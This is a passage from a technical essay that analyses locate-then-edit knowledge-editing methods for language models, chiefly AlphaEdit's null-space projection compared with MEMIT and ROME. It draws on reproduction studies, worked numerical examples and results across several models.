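MEMIT computes its update as if every direction were available. For one fact, the share of the residual it writes depends on kᵀC⁻¹k, which is a sum over directions. Suppose the unused directions contribute 3 to this sum and the used ones contribute 1, and that λ, MEMIT's weight on preservation, is tiny. MEMIT then writes nearly the whole residual, but multiplying the update by P afterwards removes the part that went through the used directions, leaving about three quarters. AlphaEdit computes its update using only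 the unused directions, so with a similarly tiny ridge penalty it would make a larger change along them and write nearly the whole residual.

Projecting MEMIT's update after computing it can also make facts in the same batch interfere with each other. If two subjects have similar keys, the update may rely on a used direction to separate them. Once the projection removes that direction, each edit affects the other subject more than it did in the original update.

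Wang and colleagues also project each step after computing it, but they train over many steps and compute a new gradient each time, so later steps can make up for what the projection removed. A closed-form editor solves only once per batch at each layer.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) deliberately solves for the update first, with MEMIT or another editor, and then applies its own projector, which makes the projection easy to add to many methods. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, also describe AlphaEdit as projecting afterwards, defining its update as MEMIT's update times P, but their results suggest that they ran something else. On English CounterFact prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT's efficacy was 5.15 and AlphaEdit's was 96.99. Removing part of MEMIT's update would be unlikely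 to raise the score that much, whereas solving inside the subspace could.

### Two thousand edits

AlphaEdit won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*. Its main experiment inserted 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) repeated the experiment using the official code, with only the changes needed to make the code run.

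The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact, under the comparison rule. The last column comes from Suresh and Hariharan, and the other scores come from Fang and colleagues.

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.85 / 10.58 / 89.48 | 65.65 / 64.65 / 51.56 | 98.90 / 94.22 / 67.88 | 99.25 / 93.40 / 68.96 |
| GPT-J | 16.22 / 18.56 / 83.11 | 98.55 / 95.50 / 63.64 | 99.75 / 96.38 / 75.48 | 99.80 / 96.05 / 75.70 |
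| GPT-2 XL | 22.23 / 24.34 / 78.53 | 94.70 / 85.82 / 60.50 | 99.50 / 93.95 / 66.39 | 99.50 / 94.60 / 66.05 |

The reproduced scores are within about one point of the originals, except on ZsRE, where the largest gap is about two points, for generalisation on GPT-2 XL.

In the best-known comparison, on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 for efficacy and MEMIT scored 65.65, but MEMIT had badly damaged the model. Its specificity was close to the 50 that a ruined model scores by chance, and its fluency had dropped from 635 to 437. In GPT-J, where MEMIT still worked, the two editors were almost level on efficacy and generalisation, and AlphaEdit led by about 12 points on specificity. RECT, which regularises the weight update to prevent excessive changes, came closer to AlphaEdit on specificity in GPT-J, at 72.22, but generalised less well, at 86.58.

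These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the projection. AlphaEdit also has a history term, which the original MEMIT lacks. Fang and colleagues include such a term when they write out MEMIT's formula for sequential editing, but if their MEMIT runs used the original method, AlphaEdit had the advantage of both the projection and the history term. They also added the projection to other editors, which tests its effect more directly.

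Fang and colleagues tested the general abilities of Llama 3 8B on six language tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and MMLU. With AlphaEdit, performance stayed near its original level through 3,000 edits, while with the other editors it was approaching zero after 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan found much the same for this model. After 3,000 edits, its MMLU score was 0.60, compared with 0.61 before editing, and its sentiment score had fallen from 0.98 to 0.94. GPT-2 XL was less stable. Its sentiment score, already low at 0.53, dropped to 0.33 after the first 1,000 edits.

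Fang and colleagues also recorded the models' hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, then reduced them to two dimensions for plotting. The states kept nearly the same distribution with AlphaEdit but shifted clearly with the other editors. This fits the theory, though the hidden states for individual prompts could have changed even though the overall distribution stayed similar.

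Preserving old behaviour did little to help the models reason from new facts. On MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining an edited fact with others, GPT-J scored only 5.03 with AlphaEdit and 3.35 with MEMIT.

### Specificity still fell

Despite the null-space constraint, AlphaEdit lowered specificity in Llama 3 8B from 89.48 to 67.88, a loss of almost 22 points. The proof does not rule this out, since it covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, which may not include those of the related subjects in CounterFact's specificity test. For a single edit, the output for another key k′ changes by r multiplied by

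kᵀPk′ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Projection removes only the similarity in used directions, so a related subject still receives much of the edit if the unused parts of its key and the edited subject's key are similar. On ZsRE, where the test questions are mostly unrelated to the edits, specificity in the same model rose only from 31.89 to 32.55.

The size of the sample also matters. When Fang and colleagues computed P from a tenth of their usual data, efficacy in Llama 3 8B fell only from 98.90 to 95.21, but specificity fell from 67.88 to 56.12. With less text, more of the directions that the model uses look unused, so P leaves them open to editing, and more edits change facts they should leave alone.

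### The unresolved fluency scores

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the scores for fluency and consistency, two measures that depend on text the model generates. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about an edited subject resembles Wikipedia text about the new object. For Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits, Fang and colleagues reported a fluency of 622.49 and a consistency of 32.40. Suresh and Hariharan got 569.48 and 3.44.

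The scores were already low before editing, so editing cannot fully explain them. In the reproduction, the unedited Llama 3 8B had a fluency of 568.69 and a consistency of 3.55, almost the same as after the edits. Fang and colleagues measured 635.23 and 24.14 for the unedited model.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect the text-generation function in the official code. It processes several prompts together and sets the starting context to the length of the shortest one. For longer prompts, this may misalign the stored attention data that the model uses to continue the text, which could make the output incoherent. They replaced the function with a standard one from the Hugging Face library and ran the prompts one at a time. The unedited models' consistency scores moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still scored low and wrote incoherent text.

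That second result suggests that editing damaged the model. The three main scores could miss such damage because they only compare the probabilities of given answers. The result also conflicts with the samples that Fang and colleagues published. After an edit that placed Lower Assam in Romania, their AlphaEdit-edited GPT-2 XL generated fluent but inaccurate travel advice that named Bari as Romania's capital, while the MEMIT-edited model repeated "Mediterranean" and "Marine". A complete collapse at 2,000 edits is also unlikely because Llama 3 8B's results on the general tasks barely changed, although those tasks need only short answers. Suresh and Hariharan do not determine whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in the editing method.

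## What each method guarantees, on one small example

Fang and colleagues dropped the preservation error from AlphaEdit's objective to let the editor fit new facts "without trade-offs". A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to show when that is possible and what happens otherwise.

### One objective and its limits

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues cover both families with one objective, which weights the fit error by λ1 and the preservation error by λ2:

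λ1‖ΔK1 − R‖² + λ2‖ΔK0‖²

This is MEMIT's objective with a second weight. Only the ratio λ2/λ1 affects the result, and that ratio is the λ in MEMIT's formula. Liu and colleagues argue that the solution becomes ROME and EMMET as λ1 goes to infinity, and a null-space editor like AlphaEdit as λ2 goes to infinity.

For a single fact and an invertible C, the solution is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

As λ1 grows, λ goes to zero, which gives ROME's formula as before. The second claim fails because, as λ2 grows, the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, so Δ shrinks to zero. This happens whenever every direction is penalised and the penalty grows without limit.

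Liu and colleagues get a projector instead because their proof assumes that the columns of K0 are linearly independent. That is impossible for a sample of 100,000 keys with 14,336 entries each, as in Llama 3.1 8B. The proof can be done without this assumption, but the result would still be a projection onto the directions orthogonal to every preserved key, and there are no such directions when C is invertible. The stability analysis in the same paper assumes that the key covariance is invertible. In the *BetaEdit* paper, Liu and colleagues also state that C typically has full rank.

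AlphaEdit is therefore the limit of a slightly different objective. It first treats every eigenvalue of C below the threshold as zero, then puts an infinite penalty on changes along the directions whose eigenvalues are still nonzero. The ridge term penalizes changes equally along all the zero-eigenvalue directions.

### Four ways to write one fact

Let W = [2, 0], so the layer returns twice the first entry of any key. The preserved keys are a = (1, 0), for which the layer returns 2, and b = (0, 0.707), for which it returns 0. Since 0.707² is about 0.5, C is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5. The new fact has the key k = (0.8, 0.6), for which the layer should return 5. It currently returns 1.6, so the residual is 3.4.

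In this example, C⁻¹k = (0.8, 1.2) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.36, so ROME's update is 3.4 × (0.8, 1.2) / 1.36 = (2, 3). MEMIT with a weight of 1 uses the same direction but divides by 2.36 instead of 1.36.

Suppose the null-space editor's threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, so that it treats b's direction as unused but not a's. The projector then removes the first entry of every key and keeps the second. The edit has to produce the whole residual of 3.4 from an entry of 0.6, which takes a weight of 3.4 / 0.6 = 5.67. A ridge penalty of 1 reduces the weight to 1.5.

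| Method | Δ | Output for k (target 5) | Output for a (was 2) | Output for b (was 0) | Preservation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard write (ROME, EMMET) | (2, 3) | 5 | 4 | 2.12 | 8.5 |
| MEMIT, weight 1 | (1.15, 1.73) | 3.56 | 3.15 | 1.22 | 2.8 |
| Projection, no ridge | (0, 5.67) | 5 | 2 | 4.01 | 16.1 |
| Projection, ridge 1 | (0, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.06 | 1.1 |

MEMIT closes 58% of the residual and does a third of the hard write's damage. Projection without a ridge penalty writes the fact exactly and leaves a unchanged, but it moves b so far that the total error is nearly twice that of the hard write. Adding the ridge penalty gives the lowest error in the table, mainly because the edit then closes only 26% of the residual. MEMIT with a weight of about 3.8 would also close 26%, with an error of 0.6 instead of 1.1.

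MEMIT's advantage in that last comparison extends beyond these numbers. Because MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, no other update can reduce one without increasing the other. For any update that AlphaEdit computes, some value of λ lets MEMIT fit the new facts equally well while disturbing the sampled keys no more, and usually less. This applies to one solve at one layer. AlphaEdit's lead of about 12 points in specificity on GPT-J, after 2,000 edits, must therefore come from something these two errors leave out. Possible sources include the choice of λ, the history term and the behaviour of keys outside the sample.

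The projection guarantees that a does not move at all, which a sum of squares cannot guarantee. This would justify a higher total if a stood for something the model uses constantly and b for something it hardly needs.

AlphaEdit's eigenvalue threshold for treating a direction as free is 0.01, and b's direction in the example is far above it. If b is (0, 0.1) instead, its eigenvalue is 0.01 and the two exact writes almost coincide. The hard write becomes (0.07, 5.57), with an error of 0.316, and projection still gives (0, 5.67), with an error of 0.321. MEMIT with a weight of 1 now removes 97% of the residual. AlphaEdit with a ridge penalty of 1 still removes only 26%, because the ridge penalty is the same however little the preserved keys use a direction.

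### Moving the preserved keys

Without b in the sample, C has the entries 1 and 0, so changes along the second direction don't affect any sampled key. Projection without a ridge penalty gives (0, 5.67), which writes the fact without changing the output for a. ROME's formula no longer applies because C has no inverse, but as b shrinks towards zero, its update also approaches (0, 5.67). MEMIT gives the same update at any positive weight, because this update brings both errors to zero.

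Fang and colleagues are right that there is no trade-off in this case, but the reason is the layout of the keys, which benefits the hard-write editors just as much. Only the ridge penalty still limits the edit.

Now suppose b is restored and the new key equals a, again with a target of 5, so the residual is 3. The hard write is (3, 0), which changes the output for a from 2 to 5 and leaves the output for b unchanged, for an error of 9. MEMIT with a weight of 1 moves the output for a halfway to the target, to 3.5. The projector maps the key to zero, so a null-space editor makes no change at any ridge strength.

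Which of these results is best depends on what a represents. If a belongs to another subject whose key coincides with the new one, the hard write has destroyed a fact it should have kept. If a is the association to be corrected, overwriting it is the purpose of the edit, and the preservation error counts the correction as damage.

### Where the cost falls

A trade-off exists when the new key has little or no component in the directions that preserved keys leave free. A hard write then causes errors in the old associations, while MEMIT divides the error between old and new according to λ. With a null-space editor, the error is in the new fact if the ridge penalty is strong, and in the outputs for any preserved keys that use directions below the threshold if the penalty is weak.

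| Editor | What it guarantees at the edited layer | What it gives up | If the new key equals a heavily used one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, EMMET | An exact write, with the smallest preservation error an exact write allows | Any limit on the size of that error | Overwrites the old value |
| MEMIT | No other update improves one error without worsening the other | A close fit, or full protection, for any particular fact | Settles between the old and new values |
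| Projection, no ridge | No change along directions above the threshold; an exact write if the projected keys allow it | Protection below the threshold, and any limit on the size of Δ | Writes nothing |
| AlphaEdit | No change along directions above the threshold; a limit on the size of Δ | An exact write, and full protection below the threshold | Writes nothing |

The guarantees for EMMET hold without the constant that stabilises its matrix, and those for projection concern the sampled keys alone.

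For a single edit, the preservation error has an upper bound in MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but not in ROME. MEMIT's error is |r|²q / (λ + q)², where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. This is largest when q = λ, so it cannot exceed |r|² / (4λ) for any key. The same reasoning gives AlphaEdit a bound of τ|r|² / (4μ), where τ is the threshold and μ is the ridge strength.

With the settings that Verma and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B (λ = 15,000, τ = 0.02 and μ = 10, with C averaged over tokens), AlphaEdit's ceiling is 30 times as high as MEMIT's for the same residual. Most edits may fall far below both ceilings. But the formulas don't guarantee that AlphaEdit, at its usual settings, disturbs old behaviour less than MEMIT does, and in the *BetaEdit* experiments its knowledge leakage often exceeded MEMIT's.

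### How much real keys overlap

*AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a new key overlaps with the preserved keys by s, the largest cosine similarity between the new key and any one of them. A score of 1 means the two keys point in the same or exactly opposite directions. For a new key of length one, AlphaEdit leaves the fraction μ / (μ + |Pk|²) of the residual unwritten, and the paper approximates |Pk|² by 1 − s².

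Here, s is 0.8, from the similarity between k and a. The approximation gives 0.36, which is exactly right because a alone accounts for the directions that the projector removes. With many preserved keys, the approximation can greatly overestimate the room for an edit. If b's direction also counted as used, s would still be 0.8, but Pk would be zero and AlphaEdit could write nothing. A high score does show a conflict if the matching key lies in protected directions, but a low score is only weak evidence that there is room for an edit, because a new key can be quite unlike every preserved key and still lie entirely in directions that they use between them.

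The average score was 0.23 for CounterFact, 0.53 for ZsRE and 0.79 for a dataset that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built to have high overlap. On that dataset, AlphaEdit's editing score averaged 11.82% lower for high-overlap edits than for low-overlap ones.

That decline is milder than you might expect from their formula. With their assumed ridge strength of 0.1 for a single edit, the unwritten share of the residual would rise from about 13% at an overlap of 0.55 to 51% at 0.95. One explanation is that a model can often produce the new answer even when the layer returns only part of the intended value.

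High overlap also did not consistently favour MEMIT. Under the top-prediction rule, AlphaEdit's efficacy on the high-overlap dataset was 78.67 in GPT-2 XL, against 70.66 for MEMIT. In GPT-J, MEMIT was ahead on both efficacy (98.95 against 97.24) and generalisation (90.19 against 82.33). AlphaEdit also did better on ZsRE than on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, even though ZsRE has the greater overlap, perhaps because CounterFact's residuals are about four times as large. Liu, Zhang and colleagues respond to the conflict by letting the editor use some of the directions that AlphaEdit excludes.

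*FisherEdit* provides more direct evidence of overlap because it changes the projector while keeping the facts the same. Lowering AlphaEdit's threshold in Llama 3 8B made the projector remove more directions, which raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. This suggests that the new facts rely on some of the same directions as the preserved keys.

### Correcting what the model already knows

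Most practical edits are corrections, so the model already has a key for the subject, and the Wikipedia sample may well contain it. A null-space editor may still make the edit, even though it blocks the edit when k equals a in the example. Verma and colleagues average C over about 400,000 tokens and use a threshold of 0.02. A key that occurs once adds its squared length divided by 400,000 to the average along its own direction, so it would need a squared length of 8,000 to lift that direction above the threshold by itself.

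A landmark that the sample mentions once can therefore remain easy to edit. That one mention also does little to protect the landmark when the editor writes facts about others. The projector protects directions that many keys share or that a few very long keys use, and a rare name's key may use neither kind.

Neither a penalty on ΔK0 nor a projector can change the Space Needle's city and separately hold its architect fixed. The Space Needle has nearly the same key whether the prompt asks for its city or its architect, and an edit to the city replaces the whole value that the layer returns for that key. Other facts about the subject therefore have to be protected earlier, during the search for the new value, for example by ROME's penalty on changing the model's predictions about what the subject is.

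The conflict becomes severe when one batch contains several facts about one subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) compares two sets of 100 edits with the same relations and objects. Every subject is different in the first set, and every subject is "John Smith" in the second. MEMIT's efficacy was 99% on the first set and 38% on the second in Llama 3 8B, and 100% and 27% in GPT-J. Success also declined when the subjects were different but their keys were close together.

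In the small example, if two facts share the key k but one requires the output 5 and the other requires 1, no update can write both exactly. As the weight on preservation goes to zero, the output MEMIT gives for k approaches 3, the midpoint. Projection would not separate the two facts either, since their keys would still be identical.

No choice of Δ can solve this problem, but a better choice of value can solve part of it, because a real value has thousands of entries and can carry several facts. Dong and colleagues changed the first step of editing to search for a single value that makes the model give all the required answers about a subject. Efficacy on the "John Smith" set rose to 71% in Llama 3 8B and 51% in GPT-J, while the results for distinct subjects hardly changed.

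### When an edit should spread

An edit needs some overlap to reach a paraphrase, but overlap is harmful when it carries the edit to a neighbouring fact. A paraphrase might have the key (0.9, 0.436), which points slightly more towards a than the original key does. The hard write gives it 91% of the intended change. Projection without a ridge penalty gives it 73%, because the edit reaches the paraphrase only through the second entry of its key.

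Translation is a harder case. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and tested them in other languages, where the same subject has a different name and therefore a different key. With ROME at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the edit that reached the translated key was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and less than 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu.

AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact followed a similar pattern, with scores of 97.0 in English and 89.6 in German, but only 58.7 in Hindi, 57.9 in Chinese and 54.1 in Urdu. ROME scored only 50.8 even in English, so we can't learn much from its results about whether projection helps or hinders transfer.

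More overlap between keys did not reliably raise efficacy. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give matching subjects similar internal representations in different languages. For ROME, the share reaching the German key rose from 0.21 to 0.86, but efficacy in German fell from 72.6 to 61.2. In Urdu, the share rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and efficacy rose from 46.7 to 59.2.

The remaining obstacle is in the values. Before the fine-tuning, the change that a German edit would have needed had a component perpendicular to the English residual and 0.91 times as long. A single-fact edit adds only a multiple of its own residual to other outputs, so replacing C⁻¹ with P cannot supply that component.

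## How far the null-space guarantee holds in real models

AlphaEdit's proof applies to a real model only under several assumptions. Some directions must actually be unused, and the projector must be what protects existing behaviour. The sampled keys must represent everything worth preserving. Finally, if the outputs of a few layers stay the same, the whole model's answers must stay the same too.

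### The threshold decides what counts as unused

Because C usually has full rank, AlphaEdit relies on a threshold to treat some directions as unused. Fang and colleagues give the threshold as 0.01. Liu and colleagues, who developed the rival editor BetaEdit, use 0.02 and attribute the practice to AlphaEdit. The released code probably uses 0.02 as well, because Zhao and Zhu (2026), who ran the official implementation with its official settings in *Specialists Learn Faster*, had to change the threshold from that value.

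Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the scale of C. Fang and colleagues define C as a sum over 100,000 sampled keys, whereas MEMIT uses an average. A threshold of 0.02 on the average is equivalent to 2,000 on the sum.

The threshold is much more likely to apply to the average than to the sum. *FisherEdit* reports that in Llama 3 8B, where a key has 14,336 entries, only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold. If a threshold of 0.01 applied to the sum, each remaining direction would have an average eigenvalue below 0.0000001, and together they would contribute less than 0.0015 to the mean squared length of a key. With a ridge penalty of 1, AlphaEdit would then write about 0.1% of the residual for a typical key, yet it edits this model successfully.

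If the threshold does apply to the average, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.019 counts as unused, even though the squared components of 100,000 sampled keys along it add up to 1,900.

AlphaEdit's default threshold of 0.02 leaves more than 99% of directions open to edits in Llama 3 8B, but it can leave none in another model. Zhao and Zhu trained small models on invented biographies to study how the order of the training data affects later updates, and AlphaEdit was one of four editors they tried. Layer 4 of their 12-layer, 110-million-parameter model had no null space at 0.02, so the projector for that layer would have been zero, and they raised the threshold to 0.1. Layer 4 was also the last layer they edited, and in the scheme that AlphaEdit takes from MEMIT, the last layer writes whatever part of the change remains after the earlier layers are edited.

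Even with the higher threshold, AlphaEdit did not preserve other facts better than MEMIT. Over the same 60 edits to a model trained on shuffled records, AlphaEdit changed 3.2% of the answers about other people and MEMIT changed 2.2%. In a model trained with recent records in date order, the figures were 1.2% and 0.9%. These differences are small, and the looser threshold may account for them.

### Leakage below the threshold

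Liu and colleagues measure knowledge leakage as

‖(W + Δ)K0 − V0‖

where Δ is the sum of all updates so far and V0 holds the original outputs for the preserved keys. Since WK0 = V0, this equals ‖ΔK0‖, the square root of the preservation error. An exact null-space editor would score zero after any number of edits.

Liu and colleagues tracked leakage over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero and kept growing, with or without the history term, and it often exceeded MEMIT's.

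A null-space editor can leak more than a hard-write one because the two objectives penalise weight changes differently. MEMIT penalises a change along a direction in proportion to that direction's eigenvalue. AlphaEdit forbids changes along directions with eigenvalues above a threshold and applies the same ridge penalty to all other directions. Each entry in the table is the penalty on a weight change of size one, using Liu and colleagues' settings and assuming that C is an average over tokens. Those settings are a preservation weight of 15,000 for MEMIT, and a threshold of 0.02 and ridge strength of 10 for AlphaEdit.

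| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 10 |
| 0.019 | 285 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 450 | No change allowed |

The AlphaEdit and MEMIT penalties are equal at an eigenvalue of about 0.0007. For directions with eigenvalues between that value and the threshold, AlphaEdit gives less protection than MEMIT, by a factor of up to 30. Which editor disturbs old behaviour more overall depends on how much of each new key lies along those directions.

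Leakage is only a rough guide to damage, because a change that no later layer reacts to counts as much as one that alters an answer. In Fang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B kept its scores on general tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, so a model can tolerate some leakage. But the tolerance varies by model. When Liu and colleagues removed the leakage penalty from their own editor, efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits fell from 89.0 to zero in Llama 3 8B, but only from 96.6 to 95.9 in GPT-J.

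Leakage at one layer also weakens the guarantee for the next. AlphaEdit computes the projector for layer 5 from keys in the unedited model. If an edit shifts the outputs of layer 4, it also shifts the keys that reach layer 5, and the projector no longer quite matches them.

Edits can change a model's behaviour even on the kind of text that supplies the preserved keys. *FisherEdit* tracks perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, during 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Perplexity rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000 with the paper's own editor, and rose more with AlphaEdit. It would have stayed constant if an exact guarantee had covered this text.

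### Does the projector do the protecting?

*FisherEdit* (October 2026) switches off parts of AlphaEdit to see which matter. Its CounterFact experiments apply 975 edits in batches of 100. At the default threshold, each entry of the projector P is close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, in every edited layer of the models the paper examines.

P's resemblance to the identity is weak evidence by itself that the projection has little effect. Removing 50 of 14,336 directions lowers the average diagonal entry of P only from 1 to 0.9965, however important those directions are. Suppose two unrelated subjects have the keys (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). If an editor writes a fact for the first subject with the smallest possible weight change, the second receives 90% of the effect, because both keys have a large first entry. If the editor first projects out that coordinate, the second subject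 receives none of the effect. A projector close to the identity could therefore still matter a great deal if real keys share large components in this way.

A better test is to run AlphaEdit with and without P at the same ridge strength. When *FisherEdit* does this in Llama 3 8B, the efficacy, generalisation and specificity curves with P nearly coincide with those without it over most of the range of ridge strengths.

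The ridge penalty had a much larger effect. At a strength of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed even with the projector in place. At 0.0001, the updates spiked occasionally but did not keep growing. At 0.001 and above, they stayed bounded.

Once the updates were stable, strengthening the ridge penalty made little difference. Between strengths of 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points in Llama 3 8B, 0.4 in Olmo 3 7B and 1.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, specificity was slightly higher at the weaker setting (74.95) than at the stronger one (73.25). The penalty seems to prevent runaway updates, but making it stronger does not appear to protect neighbouring facts better.

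Other results in the same paper suggest that the projector does help. *FisherEdit* includes a control editor with a history term and a plain ridge penalty of 0.001 but no projector. In Llama 3 8B, its specificity was 72.22, against 74.95 for AlphaEdit at the same ridge strength, and both had an efficacy of 99.90. Reordering the edits changed specificity by only about 0.3 points, so the 2.7-point gap is unlikely to be noise. If the two runs differed only in the projector, the projector improved specificity slightly.

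Computing the covariances and projectors took 10.8 hours on one graphics card, while every hundred edits took a little over three minutes. A stricter threshold raises specificity further but makes new facts harder to write.

Fang and colleagues got a very different result when they added their projection code to three existing editors: MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, which limits how strongly the edited matrix can amplify small changes. They report average gains of 28.24% in editing performance and 42.65% in general ability. When they grouped facts by topic, with at least 300 per group, the editors with projection scored over 90% on the average of efficacy and generalisation, even in the hardest groups. The versions with projection also shifted the models' hidden states least on four measures.

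Both sets of results can be right, because the comparisons may not isolate the same thing. *FisherEdit* keeps the ridge penalty and the history term in both versions it compares and removes only P from one. In Fang and colleagues' formulas, turning MEMIT into AlphaEdit also replaces C with the identity matrix inside the inverse, which introduces a ridge penalty, although they describe their addition as a single line of code. The methods they modified may have gained a history term too.

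Multiplying a finished MEMIT update by a near-identity P should change very little, because MEMIT already keeps its updates small along the heavily used directions that P removes. So most of the reported gain probably came from something else that changed along with the projection.

The poor performance of the original editors also matters. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, PRUNE had a specificity of 49.82 and had damaged the model about as badly as MEMIT had. Compared with editors in that state, any addition that prevents a collapse will look like a large improvement, and a ridge penalty can prevent one without a projector.

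Liu and colleagues compared the methods more evenly by giving every locate-then-edit method a history term. After 300 single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, scored by the top-prediction rule, specificity was 13.7 with AlphaEdit and 13.8 with MEMIT. In Llama 3 8B, it was 19.4 with AlphaEdit and 21.5 with MEMIT, against 22.3 before editing. AlphaEdit generalised better in Llama 3 8B, scoring 71.5 against MEMIT's 61.0. With the history term in both methods, projection did not improve specificity, at least over a short sequence.

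*FisherEdit* and Liu and colleagues both propose replacements for AlphaEdit, so there was an incentive to find fault with projection, just as Fang and colleagues had an incentive to credit it. A fairer test would switch the projector, the ridge penalty and the history term on and off separately, on the same 2,000 edits.

### What the sample leaves out

Even an exact projector would protect only what the sampled keys cover. When Fang and colleagues halved their Wikipedia sample, specificity on CounterFact fell by 4.4 points in Llama 3 8B and by 4.6 in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while efficacy fell by less than four points in each model. Their results for a fifth and a tenth of the sample are less certain for the two GPT models, because several entries are identical and may be copying errors.

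These losses are hard to reconcile with *FisherEdit*'s results. A projector computed from too little text should at worst protect nothing, and in that paper the editor with no projector scored less than three points below AlphaEdit on specificity. But in Fang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B's score fell by almost 12 points when the projector was computed from a tenth of the sample. Perhaps the projector matters more after 2,000 edits than after 975. The two papers' projectors may also differ in scale or threshold.

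Editing may be especially likely to damage skills that seldom appear in an encyclopaedia. After the CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, *FisherEdit* reports noticeable drops with AlphaEdit on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's own editor preserved performance better on both. But it uses 1,000 questions from MMLU to select which weights to protect, and MMLU's exam format is closer to GPQA than Wikipedia is, so some of the editor's advantage on GPQA may come from the choice of text.

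### Results on other models

The proof concerns the outputs of a weight matrix, and models process those outputs differently. Suresh and Hariharan, who propose no rival editor, applied AlphaEdit to five newer models, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity, using the comparison rule for CounterFact and the top-prediction rule for ZsRE.

| Model | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | ZsRE, before | ZsRE, after |
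|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 / 17.0 / 85.1 | 91.7 / 87.0 / 60.0 | 29.9 / 29.2 / 26.4 | 88.0 / 82.4 / 24.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 13.6 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 90.9 / 66.5 | 32.7 / 31.6 / 28.2 | 92.9 / 87.2 / 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7 / 18.8 / 84.0 | 99.8 / 88.8 / 80.0 | 40.9 / 38.7 / 37.2 | 96.8 / 90.0 / 46.3 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 / 45.0 / 54.5 | 48.9 / 50.0 / 49.7 | 2.2 / 2.2 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
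| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 / 16.6 / 86.1 | 45.3 / 48.2 / 55.2 | 10.9 / 10.2 / 12.4 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.5 |

AlphaEdit worked best on Qwen2.5 3B, where CounterFact specificity fell by only four points. It also successfully wrote the new facts into Llama 3.2 1B, but specificity fell by 25 points. The same method, with the same proof, can therefore do very different amounts of damage to related facts.

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because something was wrong before the first edit. An unedited model should score low on efficacy, as the other four do, but Phi-3 scored 46.4, which is close to chance. It also answered only about 2% of ZsRE questions correctly. Suresh and Hariharan found that it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability when only one of them was correct.

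They suggest that the cause may be Phi-3's fused matrices. Phi-3 stores several attention matrices as one, and does the same with two matrices in the feed-forward block, so code written for separate matrices might mishandle them. But fusing matrices doesn't change what a model calculates, and W, the matrix that AlphaEdit edits, is not fused. Fusing also cannot explain near-random answers from an unedited model, unless the test code misread the weights. A fault in loading or scoring the model seems more likely.

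The failure on Gemma 2 is more convincing. Suresh and Hariharan first corrected a scoring error in which the tokenizer added a start-of-text marker to each target answer, shifting the scores by one position. The unedited model then gave sensible probabilities, 0.20 for "Paris" and 0.0001 for "Berlin". But editing still reduced its ZsRE scores almost to zero and brought all three CounterFact scores close to 50, which indicates a ruined model.

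Suresh and Hariharan conjecture that a normalisation step causes the failure here. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden state, which they think might invalidate the mathematics of the projection. But the proof still holds with normalisation, because if Δk₀ = 0, the output of W for k₀ stays the same, and normalising the same vector gives the same result.

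However, normalisation could interfere with writing the new fact by keeping the full intended change from reaching the model. That could explain the low efficacy but not, by itself, the damage to everything else. Incomplete writes may contribute to that damage by leaving large residuals, so that later updates become larger and leak more through directions below the threshold. Nobody has tested this in Gemma 2.

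Results on Olmo 3 also count against the conjecture. Olmo 3 normalises the output of its feed-forward blocks too, yet in *FisherEdit*'s tests AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 99.48 and a specificity of 72.76 on the 7B model. AlphaEdit also did well on Mistral 7B, with an efficacy of 99.90 and a specificity of 76.91. On Qwen2.5 7B, efficacy was 100.00 but generalisation was only 64.15. *FisherEdit* presents a competing method, so its tests are unlikely to be biased in AlphaEdit's favour.

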